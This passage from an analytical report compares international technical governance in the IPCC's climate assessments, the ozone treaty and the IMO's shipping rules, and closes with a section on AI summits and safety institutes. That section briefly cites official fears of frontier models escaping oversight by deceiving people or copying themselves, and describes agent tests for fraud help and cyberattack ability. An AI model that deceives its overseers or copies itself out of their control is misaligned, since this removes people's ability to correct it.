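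Governments did not commission the special report. In January 2024 they agreed on the products of the seventh assessment, and the only special report on the list was one on cities, which they had promised years earlier. But they later approved an outline for the physical science report that included a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points. Governments therefore probably influence the coverage of catastrophe most at the scoping stage, when a topic can drop out before drafting begins.

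### What approval buys: the 1.5°C report

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that governments that have agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary later as the opinion of activists. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* describes approval as a way to secure governments' buy-in and their agreement to treat the reports as definitive. But as that study's title suggests, a government's politicians may not know what it approved.

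The special report on 1.5°C tested this defence. Small island states had pushed for the 1.5°C goal in Paris in 2015, and the conference invited the IPCC to report by 2018 on the effects of that much warming and how to avoid exceeding it. Governments approved the summary in South Korea in October 2018. It found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero around 2050. It also projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and almost disappear at 2°C.

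The United States joined the consensus to accept the report but said this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, at COP24 in Katowice, Poland, the Maldives proposed on behalf of small island states that the subsidiary body for scientific advice "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Neither side gave way, so the body's discussion ended without a conclusion. In its final decision, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

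All four objectors belonged to the panel that had approved the summary, so approving it clearly did not commit them to supporting its message in another forum. However, they objected only to a verb and did not ask the conference to reject any finding. At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, governments adopted by consensus a decision that included the 45 per cent cut and net zero around mid-century. The argument that approval makes findings hard to disown therefore holds up fairly well over several years, but much less well over several weeks.

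### Rules for counting emissions

The 2018 UN climate conference in Katowice could not agree to welcome the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but it did adopt detailed rules on how countries must report their emissions. These rules use methods that the IPCC has been developing since the 1990s through a separate task force. Governments approved the main guidelines in 2006 and a refinement in 2019.

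The basic method multiplies the amount of an activity by an emission factor. For example, ordinary bituminous coal releases about 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, so a power station that burns 10,000 terajoules of it in a year emits about 946,000 tonnes. The guidelines have three tiers. A country with little data can use the IPCC's standard factors, a better-equipped one uses factors measured within its borders, and the most demanding tier relies on detailed models or direct measurement. Poor countries can therefore start reporting at once and improve later.

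Technical experts still have to make choices that affect countries differently. To add up different gases, they convert each into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane warms the planet about 28 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years, but about 84 times as much over 20 years. Choosing between these periods means deciding how much the next two decades should count, which is a value judgment. The Paris rules use the 100-year value from the IPCC's fifth assessment. Using the 20-year value instead would triple the weight of methane and greatly increase the reported emissions of countries with many cattle or leaky gas pipelines.

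The Katowice rules require countries to submit a report every two years, with an emissions inventory based on the 2006 guidelines and a description of progress towards their own targets. Outside experts review each report, and then other governments can question the country about it. Most developing countries had previously reported under looser rules than rich ones. All countries now follow the same basic system, but a developing country that lacks capacity can use specified exceptions, such as reporting three greenhouse gases instead of seven. It must explain why it needs the exception and estimate when it will no longer need it.

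These reporting rules were easier to agree on than emission cuts because they leave each country's target unchanged. Reviewers may not judge whether a target is ambitious enough, and the Paris Agreement requires the system to be non-punitive. Rich countries wanted comparable figures from China and other large emitters, while developing countries obtained exceptions and a promise of support. Governments also left emissions from international ships and aircraft out of national totals, which avoided a dispute over which countries they belonged to.

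Compliance has been fairly good. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. By November 2026, countries had submitted 140 and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to the UNFCCC draft. That leaves more than 50 parties to the Paris Agreement without a report almost two years after the deadline.

The inventory methods have weaknesses too. *Refining national greenhouse gas inventories* criticises the IPCC for keeping its 1996 drafting process, in which experts nominated by governments combine the evidence by judgement. It favours a structured, quantitative synthesis of the large datasets now available. Political disputes have also affected this work. In 2025 governments needed two sessions to agree on the outline of a guide to counting carbon dioxide removal, as Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reports. They reached agreement,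 however, at the same session where they again failed to set a timetable for the main reports.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" every five years, in which countries review their collective progress before setting new targets. The first, which ended in 2023, drew on the IPCC's sixth assessment and led to a call for countries to transition away from fossil fuels. The second is due to finish at COP33 in late 2028, and governments have been unable to agree whether the IPCC's next three reports should be ready by then.

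They have failed to do so at six sessions in a row since January 2024. The session in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025 ended more than 30 hours late (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed seven proposals to the four listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

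| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Reports ready before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya are among the countries that have resisted the faster schedules. India argues that scientists from developing countries need time to take part properly, and that the IPCC does more than serve one climate process. Saudi Arabia points to overlapping reviews and the limited capacity of many governments. Supporters of the faster schedules include many rich countries and nearly 80 climate-vulnerable ones, among them small islands and the least developed countries (AFP, *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports*,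 2026).

A stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions would probably suit Saudi Arabia and Russia, which export large amounts of oil and gas. This explanation works less well for India, which imports most of its oil, or for Kenya. The concern about capacity is also genuine. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part when the panel met online in December 2026. But many of the poorest countries, which have the least capacity, still want the reports early.

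The faster schedules would also achieve less than their supporters first hoped. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the physical science report would be ready by then. A proposal from Antigua and Barbuda would have delivered all three reports by April, but it did not make the final list. Under options 1 and 4, ministers would still have the other two reports by COP33.

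By March 2026 the dispute had spread to routine business, and delegates could not approve the minutes of three earlier sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to identify which countries had taken which position. India replied that the number of countries behind a position does not matter in a body that works by consensus. Saudi Arabia warned that postponing the timetable could also delay the budget.

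Author meetings cost money, so a budget that pays for them on certain dates favours one schedule over another. The Addis Ababa session ended with neither a timetable nor a budget. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not legally have spent even the money it already had. Early on 4 December, governments agreed on a partial budget, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, called that statement "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

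Governments postponed the decision on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided by the end of 2026. The delay therefore gives the governments that favour a slower timetable much of what they want without a decision in their favour. In most of the earlier cases, a veto preserved an existing text or rule, but here the faster options expire one by one while governments disagree. More than 250 scientists have pledged to deliver the reports promptly anyway, but governments must still meet to approve the summary.

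### The IPCC at the 2025 and 2026 conferences

The climate conferences have continued to use IPCC findings, though each side tends to choose the ones that help it. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, governments agreed that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, a figure from the IPCC's sixth assessment. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had resisted the carbon budget in 2013, but developing countries also have a reason to quote it, because it shows how much of the budget rich countries used first.

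COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, launched the second stocktake. Rich countries and the least developed ones called for the IPCC's seventh assessment without delay, while large developing economies opposed a rushed timetable (Roychowdhury, *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*, 2026). A late draft of the conference's main political text repeated the carbon budget figure, cited the IPCC on how far rich countries should have cut emissions by 2020, and noted that they had fallen short. In draft conclusions on research, the subsidiary body for scientific advice took its latest temperature figures from the World Meteorological Organization and mentioned the IPCC only in a list of organisations whose statements it had noted (UNFCCC, *Research and systematic observation*, 2026).

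The main text then collapsed. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, that the EU threatened to leave unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels, but many developing countries would not accept that reference. They note that many of those countries were willing to adopt the text as it stood, so the EU preferred no declaration to a weak one.

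Delegates still adopted separate decisions on finance, adaptation and technology, including seven on technology. They failed to agree on the work programme for cutting emissions or on what national targets should contain, and deferred both to the next conference. On these working-level items, as in the IPCC's own business, governments could agree on how to support or measure climate action, but not on questions that might increase the pressure on particular countries to cut emissions.

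## Ozone and shipping emissions: two technical regimes compared

Unlike the UN climate convention, the treaties on ozone and on pollution from ships have voting rules, and both allow a majority to tighten technical limits without waiting for every country to ratify the change. Governments have used that power under the ozone treaty to phase out a class of chemicals. They have used a similar power under the shipping treaty for decades, but in 2025 and 2026 they failed to use it to adopt a charge on greenhouse gases.

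### From a treaty without limits to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer and can harm crops and plankton.

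Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, a framework treaty that commits them to cooperate on research but sets no limit on any chemical. They had also tried to agree on limits, but each side favoured a control it had already met. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans and wanted others to do the same, while the European Community had capped its production capacity and preferred a cap.

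Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Strong evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole did not come out until weeks after the signing. The ozone layer is now healing, and the United Nations (2018) expects it to recover by around mid-century.

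### The expert panels and the adjustment rule

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. Three panels write these assessments, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics. Governments nominate many of the experts but do not approve the reports line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries.

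The technology panel has committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration and firefighting, and many of their members come from industry. Engineers from electronics companies, for example, helped show that manufacturers could clean circuit boards without CFCs, or skip the cleaning. Such members may favour products their employers sell, but they also know what works in a factory. Once a binding limit existed, companies had a reason to send them, because the companies would soon need substitutes for the restricted chemicals.

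Parties can turn the panels' findings into binding rules through a procedure called adjustment, set out in UNEP's *Article 2*. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The change needs no ratification by parliaments and normally binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after official notice.

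The original rule required the two-thirds of parties backing a change to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the heaviest users. The 1990 amendment published by UNEP replaced this requirement with the double majority, which lets developing countries as a group block a change.

The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. They took effect just over eight months after the parties adopted them in London, while an amendment from the same meeting needed ratification and took more than two years. In 1992 the parties moved the CFC phase-out forward to 1996, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that this adjustment was also binding on all of them.

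An adjustment can be very small. In 1995 the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that caps hydrochlorofluorocarbons, weaker ozone-destroying chemicals used as temporary substitutes. That cut one part of each rich country's allowance by about a tenth.

The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without a vote. The voting rule may still have helped, since a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise, but the record cannot show how often this happened. The rule also covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

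### An exemption for American farms

Farmers inject methyl bromide, a gas, into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The gas also destroys ozone, and in 1997 the parties agreed that rich countries would end most production and imports by 2005. To get an exemption for a "critical use", a country had to show that losing the gas would cause significant market disruption, that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and that it was making a proper effort to find one.

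In 2003 the United States asked for about 9,921 tonnes of the gas for 2005, or 39 per cent of the amount it had used in 1991. A committee of fumigation and farming specialists under the technology panel examined the request crop by crop. It considered whether growers in similar conditions managed without the gas and whether better plastic sheeting over the fields would reduce the amount needed. The committee asked for more data where it could not tell.

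The committee's advice went to the parties' meeting in Nairobi that November. The EU wanted to limit exemptions to 30 per cent of 1991 levels, the United States wanted larger exemptions, and the meeting ended without a decision. The parties met again in Montreal in March 2004 for the first extraordinary meeting in the protocol's history. They allowed American users 8,942 tonnes but capped new production and imports at 7,659 tonnes, or 30 per cent of the 1991 level. The remaining 1,283 tonnes had to come from existing stocks. Despite the earlier deadlock, the parties adopted this compromise by consensus, without a vote.

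The specialists could judge whether a tomato grower had an alternative, but not how much disruption counted as "significant". Governments bargained over the total. But each exemption lasted only a year, so the United States had to justify its requests every year while alternatives improved. Its last exemption, for 2016, allowed about 235 tonnes.

### Money, substitutes and the Kigali Amendment

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to need many more refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to meet its limits. The 1990 amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Rich countries have contributed more than $4 billion. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992,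 after governments had agreed to create the fund. The protocol also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive.

Chemical companies came to see a market in replacements for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created enough demand. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than a hundred times as much, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the agency's figures, the cuts would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had made them.

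Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, island states proposed controlling them under the protocol. India and several Gulf states resisted for years, arguing in part that these gases belonged in the climate talks. At a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, the parties agreed by consensus to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent over about three decades. Scientists estimated that this could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

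Rich countries started cutting HFCs in 2019, and most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024. India, Saudi Arabia and some other hot countries have until 2028, and countries with very high temperatures can exempt some air conditioners. Since HFCs were new to the protocol, the Kigali Amendment needed ratification, and more than 160 parties have ratified it. The reluctant governments had reasons to accept it, including later deadlines, money from the fund, and the alternatives that companies such as Honeywell were already selling.

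### How the IMO changes its pollution rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is a specialist agency in London that writes safety and pollution rules for ships. Its Marine Environment Protection Committee, which is open to all member states, amends MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Annex VI of MARPOL covers air pollution.

Older shipping treaties could change only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted an amendment. The IMO's *Conventions* reports that none of the amendments to the 1960 ship safety treaty adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect. The IMO therefore introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. Amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months to take effect.

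Two-thirds of the parties voting must first adopt a change to Annex VI. It then fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors together register at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The tonnage test gives unusual weight to countries with large ship registries. Liberia and Panama together register roughly a third of the world's tonnage, mostly for foreign owners.

The procedure has worked before despite disputes over climate. In July 2011 the committee voted 49 to 5 to add energy-efficiency standards for new ships, with Brazil, Chile, China, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia opposed. The standards took effect in January 2013.

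### What the Net-Zero Framework would require

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members unanimously set a goal of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. The goal did not bind any ship, and Tristan Smith, a shipping researcher, told Carbon Brief for its *In-depth Q&A* that "what matters is how it is operationalised into a policy measure".

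The Net-Zero Framework was meant to be that measure. As approved in April 2025, it would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes. It would set two limits on the greenhouse gases released per megajoule of energy a ship uses, counting both the production and the burning of the fuel. Both limits would tighten each year. A ship that exceeded either would have to buy "remedial units", and one that did better than the stricter limit would earn credits.

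| Emissions per megajoule in 2028 | What the owner pays on that part of the emissions |
|---|---|
| Up to 77.4 grams | Nothing |
| From 77.4 to 89.6 grams | $100 per tonne |
| Above 89.6 grams | $380 per tonne |

Suppose a ship burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil in 2028, which supplies about 400 million megajoules, and emits 93.3 grams per megajoule, the framework's 2008 baseline. Its emissions exceed the stricter limit by 15.8 grams per megajoule, of which 12.1 grams fall in the middle band and 3.7 grams in the top band. The middle band accounts for about 4,850 tonnes of emissions and costs $485,000, at $100 per tonne. The top band accounts for about 1,490 tonnes and costs $567,000, at $380 per tonne. The total is about $1.05 million, or $105 per tonne of fuel.

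In September 2025, ordinary fuel cost about $484 a tonne in Singapore, and an energy-equivalent amount of sustainable methanol cost about $1,897, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Replacing one tonne of fuel oil with methanol would avoid at most 3.7 tonnes of emissions. At a charge of $380 per tonne of emissions, that would save an owner up to about $1,400, almost exactly the difference in price. At $100, it would save up to about $370, roughly a quarter of the difference, so the charges alone would give an owner little reason to use methanol to go below the looser limit. BBC's *Global breakthrough to tackle shipping emissions* reports a similar doubt from Jesse Fahnestock of the Global Maritime Forum, who thought the deal might not attract enough investment in new fuels.

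The framework was meant to fill part of this gap by rewarding ships that use very clean fuels. A Net-Zero Fund, financed by the sale of remedial units, would pay for the rewards and also help developing countries.

### Two votes and a count of speeches

| Date | What happened | Count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Members approved the draft framework | 63–16 |
| October 2025 | Members adjourned the decision on adopting it for a year | 57–49, with 21 abstentions |
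| May 2026 | Members discussed it without voting | 55 speakers for the framework and 51 for reopening it, by one count |
| December 2026 | Members did not vote and turned to a new text | |

In April 2025, 63 states voted for the framework, 80 per cent of those voting. Several Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and abstained because they thought the framework too weak. The vote only moved the draft forward, and it still needed a second vote, due six months later, to become law.

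The Trump administration tried to make that vote fail. A week before the deciding session ended, three US cabinet secretaries said they were considering port fees, sanctions and a ban on some ships from American ports if the framework passed. Carbon Brief also reports explicit threats of tariffs against countries that supported it. Trump called the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and said the United States would not comply.

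Saudi Arabia then proposed the adjournment, saying that the IMO could not adopt the framework as "a divided house". China, India and Panama, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the motion, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus moved from support to abstention. Some Pacific states moved the other way and now backed the framework as better than nothing. The adjournment needed only a simple majority, but adoption would have needed two-thirds. Votes against adjourning made up 46 per cent, although members might have voted differently on the framework itself.

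Mishra reports in *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, told delegates there were "no winners and losers" and asked them not to celebrate. The working group on the framework's technical guidelines met the following week as planned.

Nobody called a vote on the framework at the next session, which ended on 1 May 2026, so campaigners and researchers counted speeches. The Clean Shipping Coalition, which supports the framework, put the count at 55 to 51 in favour in a statement published by Sea and Job. Researchers at University College London counted 59 states willing to use the framework as the basis for further work, 24 in favour of a weaker proposal led by Argentina and seven in favour of one by Japan, according to World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. Many of the 51 states in the coalition's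 count therefore seem to have wanted changes without supporting a particular alternative. On either count, the framework had the support of a majority of the states that took a side, but not clearly two-thirds.

The two sides also disagreed about what the session had decided. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework remained the central negotiating text, while the US State Department took credit for bringing alternatives without a carbon price into the negotiations.

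### The objections to the framework

IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) records opponents' arguments that not enough clean fuel was available and that shipyards lacked the capacity to convert the fleet. Opponents also feared higher food prices, especially in developing countries, and losses for farm exporters far from their main markets. Some doubted that developing countries would have a fair say in how the fund spent its money. Supporters replied that the fund was the best way to compensate vulnerable countries, and that the fuel standard and the charge could not be separated.

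Japan offered a compromise with easier targets from 2030 and no mandatory payments, according to ENGINE's *MEPC 84 ambition vs realism clash deepens net zero divide*. Several states thought this would leave vulnerable countries dependent on voluntary contributions.

Some of the disagreement was about the amendment rule. The United States wanted any rule on greenhouse gases to use explicit acceptance, the slow procedure the IMO had abandoned for most technical changes. The United Arab Emirates argued that MARPOL was a technical treaty and that a fund needed a separate treaty. This objection suits an oil exporter, but the ozone regime gives it some support. The parties to the ozone treaty created their fund through an amendment that countries had to ratify, and used adjustments only to change limits on chemicals they had already agreed to control.

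At the same session, the Emirates proposed a resolution condemning Iran's "unlawful activities" around the Strait of Hormuz, and the committee adopted it by roll-call vote. Iran replied that the committee should remain strictly technical and was not the place to assign blame. Each government wanted the IMO to stay technical when politics threatened its own interests.

The committee also continued its routine work that week, amending Annex VI to limit sulphur and nitrogen pollution in the north-east Atlantic. A scientific working group was reviewing 48 proposed emission values for the production of fuels and 29 for their use on board, some of them for a framework that might never take effect. These values would affect what shipowners pay. For example, the Solomon Islands submitted measurements showing that one common type of gas-powered engine lets 6 per cent of its methane escape unburned,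 while the standard assumption is 3.5 per cent. A higher assumption would raise the calculated emissions of ships with these engines. Saudi Arabia asked the committee to accept verified figures from individual fossil fuel producers in place of a single default, which would help producers with low emissions.

### December 2026

The framework emerged from talks in September largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). But a working group in November ended without an agreed text, and several delegations argued that mandatory payments fell outside Annex VI. The committee met in London from 30 November. It had reserved 4 December to reconvene the adjourned session and vote, but on the first morning it gave that day to further negotiations, according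 to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

The United States again led the opposition. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a report that Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework.

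The session ended with a three-page outline for a new legal text, which Dominguez said was "not agreed text". Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. One limit would replace the two and later split in two, but the outline gives neither a date for the split nor the targets. Companies could also comply by investing in projects to clean up shipping, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. If they could keep the returns, they might profit from missing their targets. A delegate warned that companies would choose the most profitable projects and that small island states would benefit last.

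The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Governments plan to negotiate the text in April 2027 and could vote on it that October. Tonga objected that the outline merely postponed the main disputes, and Tuvalu's foreign minister said his country was willing to take its case elsewhere, such as to the International Court of Justice.

Dominguez told reporters that members had not forced a vote because changes of government and unexpected conflicts had transformed the talks, and members were looking for a compromise (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification.

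There are practical reasons to seek consensus instead of calling a vote. Governments have to certify the ships on their own registers, and those that oppose the amendment could do it badly. Objectors with enough tonnage could also block the amendment after losing the vote, and the framework's supporters may have lacked the two-thirds majority they needed. But opponents have less reason to compromise if they know that nobody will call a vote, and each postponement gives them part of what they want. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries could give up the ambition of the 2025 agreement to reach consensus.

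### Why the outcomes differ

The countries that paid to replace CFCs were also protecting their own citizens from skin cancer. Cleaner ships alone would bring no country much noticeable benefit, because ships produce a small share of global emissions, but remote exporters would notice higher freight costs. Oil exporters would lose sales if the rule worked. The ozone fund was much smaller and drew on rich countries' budgets, whereas the shipping fund would collect billions of dollars a year from the industry. Still, many governments want that money. In talks on the framework's guidelines in April 2026, 16 of the states that had supported the adjournment or abstained actively discussed the fund or the rewards, and only four refused to, according to an analysis published by Sea and Job.

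The availability of substitutes is part of the same explanation, but regulation partly creates that availability. DuPont did not have its main replacements ready in 1987, and it developed them because it expected limits on CFCs. Shipowners might likewise order more clean fuel if they expected a charge on dirty fuel. Biofuels made up only 1.2 per cent of reported marine fuel in 2025, but the rule was not in force then. The price of methanol is better evidence of a real obstacle, since owners would have to pay it for years before mass production could lower it.

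The leading state's position also differed. The United States pushed for cuts in CFCs in 1987 and for the Kigali Amendment, but it threatened supporters of the shipping framework. The 2025 votes are some evidence that this mattered. Between April and October, the price of clean fuel did not change enough to explain why so many governments changed sides, but American pressure grew sharply. This is similar to Liu's finding that organisations follow their leading state's priorities. Other explanations are possible, since Saudi Arabia was also lobbying and a government can support a draft in April more easily than a binding rule in October.

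Institutional design explains less than it first seems to, because both treaties let a two-thirds majority change technical limits without new ratification, and both have specialist advisers. Two further decisions, the Kigali Amendment and the 2011 vote on ship efficiency, help show what one can conclude from the comparison.

| Decision | Substitutes or other ways to comply | US position | Procedure | Outcome |
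|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-out of CFCs, 1990 | Available or close | In favour | Adjustment, binding on all | Adopted |
| Ship-efficiency standards, 2011 | Better ship designs, which also save fuel | In favour | Tacit acceptance | Adopted by vote |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Available for most uses | In favour | Ratification | Adopted |
| Net-Zero Framework, 2025–26 | Scarce and expensive | Against, with threats | Tacit acceptance | Not adopted |

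The Kigali Amendment succeeded even though it needed ratification, while the framework stalled under a much easier procedure. An easy amendment rule is therefore neither necessary nor enough for success. In 2011, the IMO voted to pass a climate rule over the objections of China and Saudi Arabia, so sending a question to a specialist agency does not guarantee failure. But doing so did not remove the disagreement in 2025, because governments disagreed about the rule itself, as in the second version of the five-state example.

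The cases in the table don't separate the effect of cost from that of American support. Compliance was fairly cheap and the United States was in favour in all three successes, while the framework had neither advantage. The methyl bromide dispute comes closest to a separate test, because the United States resisted a limit that other rich countries wanted. The parties kept the ban by allowing a large exemption that shrank over time, but the dispute concerned a few crops, not the fuel for most of the world's trade. Cost may also partly explain American opposition to the framework, since the United States is the world's largest oil producer.

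## Artificial intelligence: summits, safety institutes and the UN scientific panel

Governments have discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) at a series of summits since 2023, while national institutes, standards bodies and panels of scientists have done the technical work. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments. None of these bodies can give orders to states or companies. No treaty sets technical limits on AI as the ozone and shipping treaties do on pollution, and no international agency can vote on such limits.

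The worst fears concern "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These models might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or they might act against their operators' instructions in ways the operators cannot stop.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI has "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (quoted in ITPro, *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*). They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The United States, China and India all signed. Agreement was easier because the declaration called for little beyond further research and meetings and did not blame any government, unlike the paragraph on Iran that caused the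 2026 nuclear review conference to fail.

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that described the danger in more detail than the Bletchley text had. It referred to "severe" risks and gave examples, such as a model that helps terrorists obtain chemical weapons, or one that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level.

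France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which praised earlier work on safety but did not repeat the warning of catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security.

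The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first held in a developing country. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift in focus from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, starts from the idea that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". It calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust" but contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

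| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Wording on danger | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Some published their safety policies |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Severe" risks, with examples | To set risk thresholds and respect them |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | Safety as one aim among several | No new joint pledge on severe risks |
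| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first, including the US and China | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | To share data on how people use AI and test it in more languages |

The total for New Delhi later rose to 91 countries and organisations, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that the companies' promises there were voluntary. Those promises also had little to do with catastrophic risks.

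A larger membership partly explains why the subject changed. A country with few data centres and no frontier developer may worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of a model it doesn't operate. But Kenya, Nigeria and India all signed the Bletchley text, so developing countries were evidently willing to endorse a warning when the host kept the agenda narrow. The hosts of the later summits also wanted to attract investment and share the benefits of AI, and the American government changed hands between Seoul and Paris. The milder wording is therefore poor evidence that governments thought the danger had shrunk.

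### Where the technical work went

Britain launched the first national AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to build public expertise in testing models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The network has run three joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, members tested one of Meta's models on general knowledge, on several languages and on whether its answers stuck to a text it had been given. They were checking whether different teams would get the same result, and found that small choices about how to run a test could change the score. For the second, they translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In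 the third, in 2025, they tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive data, help with fraud and the ability to conduct cyberattacks.

The safety institutes' work resembles the early stages of nuclear safeguards, when experts had to agree on how to measure plutonium before anyone could report that some was missing. Their work makes national results more comparable, but the institutes have not agreed on what level of risk is unacceptable.

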